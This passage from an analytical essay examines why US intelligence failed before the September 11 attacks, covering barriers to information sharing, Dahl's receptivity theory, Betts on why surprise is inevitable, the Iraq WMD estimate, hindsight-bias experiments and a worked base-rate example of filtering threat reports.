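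The Minneapolis agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop, but they doubted they had enough evidence of a crime for an ordinary warrant. A special intelligence warrant required them to show probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters decided this link was too weak and refused to apply for the warrant.

A headquarters agent complained that the request seemed designed to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent said this was not going to happen.

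On 13 September, two days after the attacks, British intelligence told the United States that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. After the attacks, Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian terrorist already in American custody, also recognised him from the camps. The Commission judged that either piece of information would have broken the deadlock if it had come earlier. It also believed that news of Moussaoui's arrest might have led al Qaeda to abandon the operation.

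Agents in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York all had leads relevant to the plot, but Zegart found that none knew about the others' work. Tenet heard about Moussaoui on 23 August, but he regarded the matter as an FBI case and did not discuss it with the FBI or the White House. The acting director of the FBI did not learn of Moussaoui's arrest until 11 September.

### What kept the information apart

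Some officials withheld information because they believed the law required it, while others were protecting a source or did not think the case was theirs.

#### The wall

"The wall" was the name for rules restricting how FBI intelligence investigators shared information with criminal investigators and prosecutors. The rules existed partly to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants, which do not require evidence of a crime, to avoid the stricter requirements of criminal law.

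In August 2001, one of the Cole investigators read the request to find Mihdhar and wanted to join the search. The FBI analyst who had written it told him he could not because he was a criminal investigator. She also thought he had to destroy his copy. She consulted the FBI's national security lawyers and told him they agreed that only intelligence agents could run the case. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back.

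The 9/11 Commission found that the analyst had misread the rules. The NSA had already approved passing its information to the investigator, who could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing criminal case on the Cole. The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. The wall therefore kept information from more people than the law required, including the agents who knew most about al Qaeda. Officials who are unsure of a complicated rule have good reason to choose the strictest reading, because they may get into trouble for sharing too much.

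#### Classification and need-to-know

As in 1941, intelligence agencies limited who could read their reports to protect their sources. At the New York meeting in June, the FBI analyst had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she did not mention them. The investigators would have recognised the facility at once, because they had discovered it while working on the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa.

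The CIA analyst at the same meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles and the connection to Khallad. He later said that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. His FBI colleague assumed that he would speak up if he knew anything relevant.

Information could also fail to pass between colleagues who trusted each other. The source who identified Khallad spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer handling him usually did not translate for the FBI agent in the room. The agent received the reports that the CIA sent to other agencies, but only the CIA's internal reports included the identification. The CIA officer could not remember the identification and may not have realised that it mattered.

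Need-to-know rules work only if the person holding the information can tell who needs it. In a case spread over several countries and agencies, that person often can't, because the importance of a name or photograph depends on facts that other people hold.

#### Incompatible systems

Even an official who wanted to search for connections had poor tools. The FBI kept many of its files on paper, and Zegart reports that some agents stored theirs in shoeboxes. The bureau's computers could not search several databases at once, and storing a single document took 12 commands. Nobody could check whether the words "flight training school" appeared in the FBI's case files.

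Better software would have solved only part of the problem. Before the June meeting, the FBI analyst searched a shared database of intelligence reports for information on Mihdhar. She found the NSA's reports but nothing about his visa, because the CIA had never circulated what it knew.

Robert Mueller became director of the FBI a week before the September 11 attacks and made upgrading its computers a priority. By February 2005, his project to replace paper case files had cost $170 million, was two years late and did not work. Zegart used this to argue that a determined leader with money and political support could still fail if the organisation could not manage the change.

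#### Careers

An official who leaks a secret can be punished, but it is hard to prove that sharing a withheld secret would have prevented an attack. A senior intelligence official told Zegart that "no one's career is ever ruined" by being too restrictive with classified information. Janet Reno, the attorney general under President Clinton, told the Commission that the FBI neither trained its agents to share information with other agencies nor rewarded them for doing so.

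Tenet had tried to change these incentives by requiring officials to work in another agency before promotion to senior posts. The agencies ignored him. Managers did not want to lose their best people, and ambitious officers feared that time away would harm their prospects. Staff called exchanges between the CIA and the FBI the "hostage exchange program".

At the FBI, the surest way to advance was to work on cases that led to criminal convictions. New agents received 680 hours of training, 28 of them in counterintelligence and counterterrorism. Analysts, whose job was to find connections between cases, could not rise to senior positions, and managers sometimes had them answer phones or empty the rubbish.

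#### Nobody in charge of the case

The 9/11 Commission asked who had been responsible for following Mihdhar and Hazmi. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, said everyone involved was responsible and stressed the role of the field office wherever the suspects were. The head of the bin Laden unit did not think it was his job to direct what happened. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician to make them work as a team.

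Dividing the work also affected how the CIA handled the case of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. He had been indicted in 1996 over the Manila airliner plot, so the CIA gave his case to a branch that tracked fugitives for arrest. In June 2001, the CIA reported that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States for bin Laden. On 28 August, the bin Laden unit learned that his nickname was Mukhtar, a name that had already appeared in reports about someone apparently planning attacks. Nobody made the connection, because no office was responsible for working out what the new information meant.

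The CIA's brief of 6 August told the president that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden. He found this heartening, but nobody had checked the number, and FBI officials later admitted that it was exaggerated. The brief did not mention Mihdhar, Hazmi or the Phoenix memo.

The lack of an owner seems the most important of the five obstacles. Someone with authority over the whole case could have asked the NSA for Hazmi's surname, sought permission to show the FBI the reports and had the lawyers clarify the rules. Removing any one of the other obstacles would still have left officials waiting for someone else to act.

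### The millennium alert

The agencies had managed to share information less than two years earlier. In December 1999, Jordanian authorities arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings there. Soon afterwards, an American customs inspector caught Ressam entering from Canada with explosives he apparently intended to use at Los Angeles airport. Many people were already nervous that computers would fail at the start of the new year.

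The 9/11 Commission found that for a few weeks the government as a whole seemed to act together against terrorism. The FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, passed on a remarkable amount of information, and some intelligence reached local police departments and airport managers. The arrests were also in the news, so the public knew what to look for. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, most warnings stayed secret.

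Samuel Berger, the national security adviser at the time, held daily White House meetings with senior officials for a month and was convinced that their attention had saved lives. Zegart doubts this. Diana Dean, the inspector who stopped Ressam, credited her training and experience and did not recall anyone telling her to watch for terrorists. Customs records showed no heightened alert, and the Commission agreed that concern in Washington seemed to have played no part in the arrest.

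The alert shows that the barriers to sharing could come down when leaders and the public believed an attack was close. But it did not prevent the failure in Kuala Lumpur, which happened just as the alert was ending. The director of the CIA's counterterrorism centre remembered that operation as one of many. The head of the bin Laden unit thought his staff might have relaxed after weeks of long hours and extreme tension. An emergency can make officials share more briefly, but it also tires the people who must follow up the leads.

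### Whether sharing would have stopped the plot

The Commission did not think that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on a watchlist would, by itself, have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other members failed to get into the United States, and neither man was one of the pilots. Letting them in and following them might have revealed more, but only if the FBI had been patient and had not lost them. But in the final weeks before the attacks, officials could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and the Commission believed that detaining them could have derailed the plan.

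Zegart is more optimistic about surveillance. Hazmi is thought to have been second in command of the operation, and he met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams between May and July 2001. Following him could have exposed most of the plot. An FBI agent in San Diego told Congress that his office would have given the two men "the full court press" if the CIA had passed on what it knew. He said this after the attacks, when he already knew how important the lead was.

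The FBI's former counterterrorism chief objected that there had been an "ocean of red flags" before September 2001, including threats to shopping malls and power plants. Wohlstetter described this same difficulty, that it becomes obvious only afterwards which reports belong together.

Zegart replies that the CIA had already picked these men out. Tenet, Berger and the FBI director all received updates on the Kuala Lumpur operation, so the signal was "found and then lost". This is convincing for January 2000, when following the suspects required no knowledge of the later attacks. It is less convincing for the Phoenix memo or Mohammed's nickname, which became much more significant once people knew about the plot.

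She also argues that the CIA's failure to take any of its 11 opportunities shows something fundamental was broken. But her list has the same weakness as Jensen's comparison of disasters, since it starts from an attack that succeeded. Several of the opportunities also involved the same two men, so one early mistake could cause many later ones. A fairer test would compare these cases with leads the agencies followed successfully and with the many that led nowhere.

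## The view that warnings fail because leaders are unconvinced or unprepared

The political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks governments cannot eliminate surprise, argued that its main cause is leaders who disbelieve intelligence or respond to it too slowly. The scholar Michael Handel divided intelligence work into acquisition, analysis and acceptance, and judged that it had failed most often at acceptance. Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, describes both views in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013).

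According to Copple, American intelligence agencies gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the 1979 Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing other, sometimes contradictory, policies.

Dahl agrees that leaders have to be willing to act, but he thinks that intelligence agencies often give them too little to act on.

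### Dahl's two conditions

Dahl argues that preventing an attack requires precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to listen to it and act. He calls this willingness receptivity. He rejects the common belief that the necessary information is nearly always available and that agencies only fail to "connect the dots".

Broad strategic warnings rarely convince leaders or prepare them to act. In January 2019, the US director of national intelligence warned of the danger of a pandemic. But Dahl (2020) points out in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* that the same testimony also covered growing threats from cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. Even an official who believed all of it would not have known which threat to address first.

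Good analysis does not persuade leaders by itself. START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement* reports a talk in which Dahl said that a decision-maker won't accept an analyst's work without "some darn solid evidence". One of his examples was the FAA's response to the idea of suicide hijacking.

### Pearl Harbor and Midway

Dahl tested his theory by comparing failures with successes, which few earlier studies of surprise had done. His best-known comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later.

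An official report on Pearl Harbor, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, concluded that with greater imagination someone should have recognised the base as a likely target. But the American fleet had used an air attack on Pearl Harbor as a standard scenario in its annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 1941, a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid on the island. Dahl argues that commanders lacked precise intelligence about the Japanese plan and responded poorly to the intelligence they had.

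Before Midway, they had both. Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers in Hawaii could read only a small part of the messages they intercepted in the main Japanese naval code, but by the spring of 1942 this was enough for them to issue daily assessments of Japan's intentions. After reconstructing the Japanese grid map of the Pacific, they concluded that the target labelled "AF" was Midway, according to the Station HYPO website's *The Battle of Midway* (2025).

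Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had to choose between Rochefort's team and a rival group of officers. *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020), by the navy captain Laurance Safford, records the argument for preparing. The navy might "look silly" if the fleet prepared for an attack on 3 June and none came, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the fleet was attacked unprepared, the navy would have suffered a second Pearl Harbor with no excuse. Nimitz sided with Rochefort. The navy recalled a task force from the South Pacific, finished repairing the carrier *Yorktown* and filled Midway's airfield with aircraft.

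The comparison is useful because the navy, the enemy and the ocean were the same. But the two cases are not independent, since Pearl Harbor had made Rochefort's team work harder and Nimitz more willing to listen. The country was also at war by then, so moving the fleet carried little political risk. Midway shows what a government can do with precise intelligence and a receptive commander, but not how to get them before the first disaster.

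Dahl's main example of a foiled terrorist plot has the same limitation. In February 1993, Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the agencies that had failed to prevent it foiled the "Day of Terror" plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters, two road tunnels and other targets in New York. The FBI had an informant in the group, and the authorities arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser. In an earlier policy brief, *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl uses this case to argue that agencies can succeed without being reorganised. He also says that the February bombing had pushed investigators to look for similar groups and senior officials to listen to the investigators.

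*Intelligence and Surprise Attack* examines nine further military cases, from Korea to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa and the September 11 attacks. In his review, Herman Reinhold found the comparison of Pearl Harbor and Midway convincing but the nine military cases cursory. For example, Dahl asks why the United States failed to foresee the 1973 attack on Israel, but does not consider how receptive Israeli leaders were. Reinhold also could not see what President Lyndon Johnson might have done to stop the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however good his intelligence was. This criticism is serious because a leader who has no useful response can easily be mistaken for an unreceptive one.

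### What foiled plots have in common

In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) also counted 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen failed when the terrorists tried to carry them out, the plotters abandoned nine, and the public record does not establish what happened in 24. Police, intelligence agencies or other outside forces stopped the remaining 128.

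| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

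Some plots appear in more than one row. The chance encounters include Ahmed Ressam's arrest at the border during the millennium alert.

The plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, is typical of the domestic cases. In January 2006, the plotters brought a video of their weapons training to an electronics shop to be copied onto a DVD. An employee watched it, worried about it overnight and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group, watched it for 15 months and arrested the men after two of them tried to buy machine guns.

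Dahl concludes that the authorities usually stop plots by finding out directly what the plotters intend, rather than by piecing together subtle clues. This strongly challenges the other explanations, though information sharing mattered even at Fort Dix. The shop's video reached the FBI only because local police passed it to state officials, who passed it on.

The main weakness of the data, as Dahl acknowledges, is that it contains only failed plots. Informants may have been just as common around plots that succeeded. For example, the FBI informant who had contact with Mihdhar and Hazmi in San Diego did not expose them. *Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016) has a better design for this purpose because it analyses 150 completed and foiled plots together and includes the clues that authorities missed before successful attacks.

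The foiled plots are also better evidence about amateurs than about skilled attackers. Dahl wrote in 2008 that none of the recently disrupted plots involved al Qaeda's "first team". A group that asks a shop to copy its training video is easier to catch than one that shares its plans with only a few trusted members.

The data also provides little evidence about receptivity, because Dahl recorded how the authorities learned of each plot, but not how willing their leaders were to listen. The evidence for that half of his theory comes mostly from the case studies, which risk circular reasoning. If the only sign that a leader was receptive is that he acted on the warning, receptivity can't explain why he acted. Midway avoids this problem better than most cases, because Nimitz had a real choice between two groups of advisers.

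### The missing options before September 2001

Dahl describes President Bush and his advisers as unreceptive to warnings about al Qaeda. Clinton and Bush both told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood bin Laden was a danger, and the Commission believed that both were genuinely concerned. But they had few responses that anyone was willing to recommend.

#### The hijacked-jet exercise

Before the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, Richard Clarke tried to organise a defence against attacks from the air. The Defense Department declined to contribute, so he turned to the Treasury. The Secret Service kept working on the problem around Washington, and in 1998 Clarke chaired a paper exercise to show that the solution was inadequate.

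In the scenario, terrorists seized a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Clarke asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon's representatives said they could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base, but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, which govern when pilots may fire. No mechanism existed for doing this, and the exercise ended without a clear solution. Three years later, the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft never reached the fighter pilots over Washington.

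A better air defence would have been expensive, since NORAD was barely able to keep any bases on alert, but agreeing how to reach the president would have cost far less. The Commission accepted that preparing for suicide hijackers before any had struck would have been "a tough sell", but it criticised NORAD for never gathering the available intelligence to try to make the case.

#### Options against al Qaeda in Afghanistan

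The United States fired missiles at targets in Afghanistan in August 1998, after the embassy bombings. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then developed as many as 13 options for further strikes but recommended none of them. He thought the August attack had wasted expensive missiles on "jungle gym" training camps. He also had strong doubts about risking American lives without "actionable" intelligence.

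Officials in both administrations considered an invasion of Afghanistan almost unthinkable, and the agencies never formally discussed it together. The Commission found no sign that anyone had offered Clinton the lesser option of sending special forces or intelligence officers there or nearby. After the attack on the USS Cole in October 2000, Samuel Berger asked the Pentagon to plan a sustained air campaign against the Taliban, the movement sheltering bin Laden. Clarke drafted a formal ultimatum, but it apparently never reached the senior officials who would have had to consider it. Neither president retaliated for the Cole attack before September 2001.

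Nobody was eager to take charge of a serious campaign against al Qaeda. James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine operations, thought it was mainly a job for the military, but the Defense Department did not have the mission of ending al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan. In 1997, a CIA officer had complained to his supervisor that they were only "holding the ring until the cavalry gets here".

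The Commission called the options it had seen a "narrow and unimaginative menu". Posner called them imaginative, but even if he was right, the presidents lacked a response they were prepared to use.

Insisting on actionable intelligence also made it harder to obtain. The United States had no people of its own on the ground and depended on proxies to find bin Laden, and Shelton was reluctant to act without reliable reports of bin Laden's location. A deployment might have solved this, but it would have required bases and overflight rights from neighbouring countries and perhaps years of effort. Leaders may therefore have to make a major commitment on the basis of a general warning before they can get precise intelligence.

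Better options would not necessarily have stopped the attacks. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented them even if the new administration had adopted it immediately. The lack of options better explains why al Qaeda kept its sanctuary than why this plot succeeded.

### Why officials discount warnings

Zelikow's paradox of prevention is that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor. This was true of al Qaeda. As far as the Commission could tell, no polling organisation considered terrorism important enough to ask about in a major national survey between the start of 2000 and August 2001. A president who wanted to send troops to Afghanistan would have had to persuade a public that was hardly thinking about terrorism.

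Officials also had other problems to deal with. In 1998 and 1999, Clinton was facing impeachment, had authorised major air strikes on Iraq and was preparing for a possible war with Serbia. American diplomats had to raise al Qaeda with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia along with everything else they wanted from those countries. Dahl believes that the highest levels of the national security establishment can concentrate on only one problem at a time.

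In a review of research on warning, *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that leaders may also distrust the person giving the warning or have political reasons to reject it. Leaders' attitudes can also affect the intelligence they receive, since staff may withhold warnings from a leader who punishes bad news. A contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15* points out that the authoritarianism of Joseph Stalin and the American general Douglas MacArthur influenced their staffs.

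Earlier false alarms make the next warning less convincing, as Betts found in several of the surprise attacks he studied. This is partly reasonable, since an adviser who is often wrong deserves less trust. But for a kind of attack that has never happened, every previous alarm has been false, so officials who judge warnings by their record will nearly always dismiss the first correct one.

Officials also risk more blame for ordering an expensive precaution than for ignoring an unfamiliar danger. They have to defend the expense immediately, and if the precaution works, there may be no attack to prove that it was necessary. If they ignore the danger, plenty of their colleagues have usually done the same. Pavitt remembered that covert operations promoted by the White House had got the CIA's clandestine service into trouble before, and he did not want this to happen again.

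After a disaster, officials have more incentive to act on warnings, so they also act on more mistaken ones. Nimitz could accept looking silly in 1942 because being surprised again would have been much worse. After September 2001, American officials were anxious to arrest suspects quickly, and some of their cases were weak. In 2002, they arrested six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al Qaeda training camp. Many observers called the arrests overkill because the men were not planning an attack at the time.

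### When a novel threat gives no precise warning

Dahl's theory implies that leaders will struggle to prepare for unprecedented threats, because precise intelligence about them is rare. If leaders always wait for such intelligence, they will mostly prepare for kinds of attack they have already seen.

Dahl's data on foiled plots suggests a partial answer, which is that an informant can report what a group is planning even if no analyst has imagined the method. He therefore wants more domestic intelligence gathering, though he recognises that this harms civil liberties. But the approach works only when there are conspirators to watch. It would not have detected the coronavirus, which was probably spreading in the United States by early February 2020 at levels too low for disease surveillance to detect.

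Precise information is also not always enough, as Israel's handling of the Jericho Wall plan before 7 October 2023 showed.

Dahl's standard is too strict to apply to every use of a warning. Ikani argues that success is a matter of degree, and that a warning that improves preparedness without averting the crisis has partly succeeded.

The evidence leaders should require depends on the action they are considering. An invasion of Afghanistan in 2000 would have been hard to justify on general warnings about al Qaeda, but deciding who could authorise pilots to fire on a hijacked jet, and how to reach that person, required no knowledge of any plot. Strategic warning is often enough to justify collecting more intelligence and making preparations like these, which require few resources.

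The Commission complained that agencies sometimes match their capabilities to their mission by "defining away the hardest part of their job". The agencies accept that a known weakness would be too costly, controversial or disruptive to fix, and stop considering it. They would have less excuse for this if inexpensive measures required less evidence. But even inexpensive measures take up officials' time, and a general warning does little to help them choose which weakness to fix first.

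## The view that surprise cannot be eliminated

In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978), Richard Betts blamed more intelligence failures on leaders than on analysts, but he did not expect better leaders or better agencies to end them. He thought many sources of error were dilemmas with no solution rather than "curable pathologies".

### Betts's argument

Betts argued that analysts cannot reach certainty because their evidence is ambiguous, their judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a failure fade over time.

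Some of the ambiguity comes from secrecy. Robert Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, describes intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. Intentions may exist in only a few people's heads and can change quickly. Even when nobody is deceiving them, analysts who know deception is possible have less reason to trust accurate reports.

Sometimes no secret exists that would reveal what will happen. Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA, studied why the agency was slow to see in 1978 that the Shah of Iran might fall. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, which reviews his book, points out that in a revolution neither the rebels nor the rulers know where the struggle is going. A spy who read all their papers would still not know the outcome.

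Analysts who are ambivalent because the evidence is ambiguous may honestly report two readings of it, which leaves the choice to the leader. Jervis thinks leaders find this partly reassuring, since weak intelligence lets them follow their own preferences and gives them someone to blame afterwards.

After the 1991 Gulf War, concern about poor warning led to a major study for Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence. Its recommendations included strengthening the post of national intelligence officer for warning. The 9/11 Commission heard that these measures languished under Gates's successors.

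Betts also argued that the usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. The remedies he considered included worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, agency mergers, and rewards and penalties for analysts.

Two failures less than a year apart illustrate the difficulty. Before the war of October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because finished analyses had played down the chance of war. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American policymakers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. A Senate committee believed this had contributed to the failure. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped in the Cyprus crisis but done harm in 1973.

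Another popular remedy is to have rival advisers argue their cases in front of the leader. Betts objected that this strengthens mistaken arguments as well as correct ones, and that a leader who is not an expert will struggle to judge between experts who disagree. Leaders are also unlikely to have time to read more of the analysis themselves. Even when Betts was briefly a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses relevant to his work.

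Betts used Israel to illustrate the limits of reorganisation. After 1973, reformers proposed six changes to Israeli intelligence, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit for evaluating intelligence. Betts matched each with something the United States already had or had tried, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the 1973 attack.

Betts developed the argument in a later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) summarises its message as a version of "there is no free lunch", in that a reorganisation changes which threats an agency catches as much as how many. For instance, if an agency divides its analysts by region, they will know their countries well but may overlook a danger that crosses borders. If it divides them by subject, they may follow the danger but misunderstand the countries.

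The same conflict arose after September 2001. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* notes that people who wanted the agencies to work more closely together often also wanted them to avoid groupthink.

Betts's argument is a convincing warning against expecting perfect solutions, but it does not follow that reforms achieve nothing. A reform can create a new weakness and still prevent more failures than it causes. The practical aim is therefore to fail less often and to limit the damage when failures occur. Wohlstetter had reached a similar conclusion about Pearl Harbor, writing that since nothing will provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

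### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies warned in a national estimate that Iraq was accumulating weapons of mass destruction. The United States and its allies invaded the following March, but their search found no active weapons programmes.

Jervis uses the case to separate two meanings of "intelligence failure". An estimate can fail because later events prove it wrong, or because the analysts did poor work with the information they had. People tend to infer from a wrong estimate that the analysts did poor work, but he argues that careful reasoning from the available evidence can still lead to a false conclusion.

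The evidence against Iraq seemed to fit together. Saddam Hussein had used poison gas in his war with Iran, had sought other such weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had tried to continue afterwards despite sanctions. He was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Iraq was also secretly importing aluminium tubes that might have been for a nuclear programme.

It now appears that Saddam had realised in the 1990s that he could not develop substantial programmes under sanctions and inspections. Before the war, no intelligence agency, opponent of the war or analyst in the Arab world suggested anything close to this. Jervis doubts that anyone would have found the idea credible, and finds it hard to argue that it fitted the available evidence better than the accepted view did.

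The estimate complicates the demand for more imagination. American analysts failed to imagine that Saddam had changed course, but Jervis thinks that in another sense they were "too imaginative", because they built a picture from scattered, ambiguous reports without realising they were speculating. He complains that people who call for more imagination rarely explain how to discipline it.

He makes the same point about the flight-school reports of 2001. If al Qaeda had attacked with chemical trucks, he argues, critics would now be complaining about missed reports of Arabs enrolled in truck-driving schools, and he is sure that investigators could find such reports. He offers this as a conjecture, but it fairly challenges the view that the flight-school reports should have stood out.

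Jervis still faults the analysts for building new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. No red team attacked the prevailing view, and the analysts failed to notice that Saddam's defiance was strange whether or not he had weapons, because it made his overthrow almost certain. In Jervis's view, correcting these mistakes would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

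Jervis found little evidence for the common belief that the analysts simply told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, and the alarming analysis of the aluminium tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was much political pressure. The American agencies also resisted considerable pressure to say that Saddam was working with al Qaeda. But he accepts that the political climate discouraged critical analysis and encouraged too much certainty.

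The comparison with foreign services is weaker evidence than it looks, because services exchange reports and can make the same assumptions. They may therefore agree without having reached the conclusion independently. Their agreement helps to clear the Americans of political bias, but it does not show that the evidence was good.

### Hindsight experiments

Jervis thinks that critics often infer from a wrong answer that the method was faulty. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) provides experimental evidence of how knowing an outcome distorts judgement.

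In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, with four possible outcomes. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The others were about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients. One group learned nothing about how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four received false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

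Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had not. The increases averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In the comparison with the largest increase, students who had not read the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while students who had read that the British won gave them a 57.2% chance.

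Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, against 4.11 for those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Wohlstetter had described a similar effect at Pearl Harbor, where the outcome determined which reports looked like signals.

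Some of the increase might be reasonable, since people can learn something about a situation from its outcome. Fischhoff therefore tested whether people could set that knowledge aside. He gave 80 students the same passages with an outcome attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. For 13 of the 16 outcomes, their estimates were still higher than those of students who hadn't known. The average difference was 9.2 points, so the instruction had little effect.

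His third experiment came closest to the task of an official inquiry. He asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Of the 94, those who had read an outcome credited the others with more foresight in 14 of the 16 cases, by an average of 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff asked people to estimate the likelihood of various events on President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. If they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

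Later attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, in 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. The failures came in 2024 and 2025, and the later one concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. Meuer (2022) cites earlier research that also documented the bias outside the laboratory, in Wikipedia articles, which many authors write together, like an inquiry's report.

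Even in the original experiments, the bias was moderate. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome called it certain. But the students had no stake in the event and had read only a short passage about it. Investigators spend months or years on an event that killed people they may feel they represent, and these differences could plausibly strengthen the bias.

For inquiries, the most important finding is that trying to set hindsight aside did little to reduce its effect. The 9/11 commissioners asked themselves whether insights that seemed apparent in 2004 would have meant anything to officials at the time. This was conscientious, but it closely resembles the instruction that barely helped Fischhoff's students. An inquiry could rely more on documents from before the event, as Zegart did with the studies of the 1990s. It could also count how many equally alarming reports were not followed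 by an attack.

Fischhoff thought hindsight could also prevent people from learning. If the past seems less surprising than it was, people see little reason to change the beliefs that misled them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on his work, warns of a "seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

### An illustrative example: one real threat in 10,000 reports

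The number of harmless reports creates a problem unrelated to psychology. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 threat reports, and exactly one describes a real plot. Its filter, which could be a computer program or a team of analysts, catches 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless reports.

Even a filter this accurate wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999 false reports, or about 100. The agency is left with about 100 false alarms and at most one real warning. A flagged report has only about a 0.9% chance of being real.

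The agency can pass the flagged reports through a second filter of the same quality, and then a third. If the filters make their mistakes independently, the results improve quickly.

| Filters passed | Chance that the real report is still there | Expected false reports | Chance that a flagged report is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| One | 95% | About 100 | About 0.9% |
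| Two | About 90% | About 1 | About 47% |
| Three | About 86% | About 0.01 | About 99% |

Before any filtering, the odds that a given report is real are 1 to 9,999. A real report is 95 times as likely as a false one to pass a filter, so each filter it passes multiplies the odds by 95. After three filters, the odds are about 86 to 1 that the report is real.

Each added filter also makes the agency more likely to discard the real report. After three filters, it can trust almost any report that remains, but there is a 14% chance that it has already discarded the real one.

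#### Why the filters are rarely independent

The filters are independent if a false report that passes the first is no more likely than any other false report to pass the second. Suppose instead that half the false reports that pass the first filter also pass the second. About 50 would remain, and the chance that a flagged report is real would be less than 2% rather than 47%. If all of them passed the second filter, it would not improve that chance at all.

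Real agencies often make the same mistakes. Two teams may read reports from the same informant, or hold the same belief about what the enemy wants. An adversary who plants false evidence will try to make it convincing to everyone. Jervis describes how, before the Iraq war, people became more confident in the weapons assessment because everyone else believed it, although agencies disagreed on particular points such as the tubes. Israel's red teams of September 2023 largely shared the assumption about Hamas that they were meant to question.

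#### Why novelty makes the sum harder

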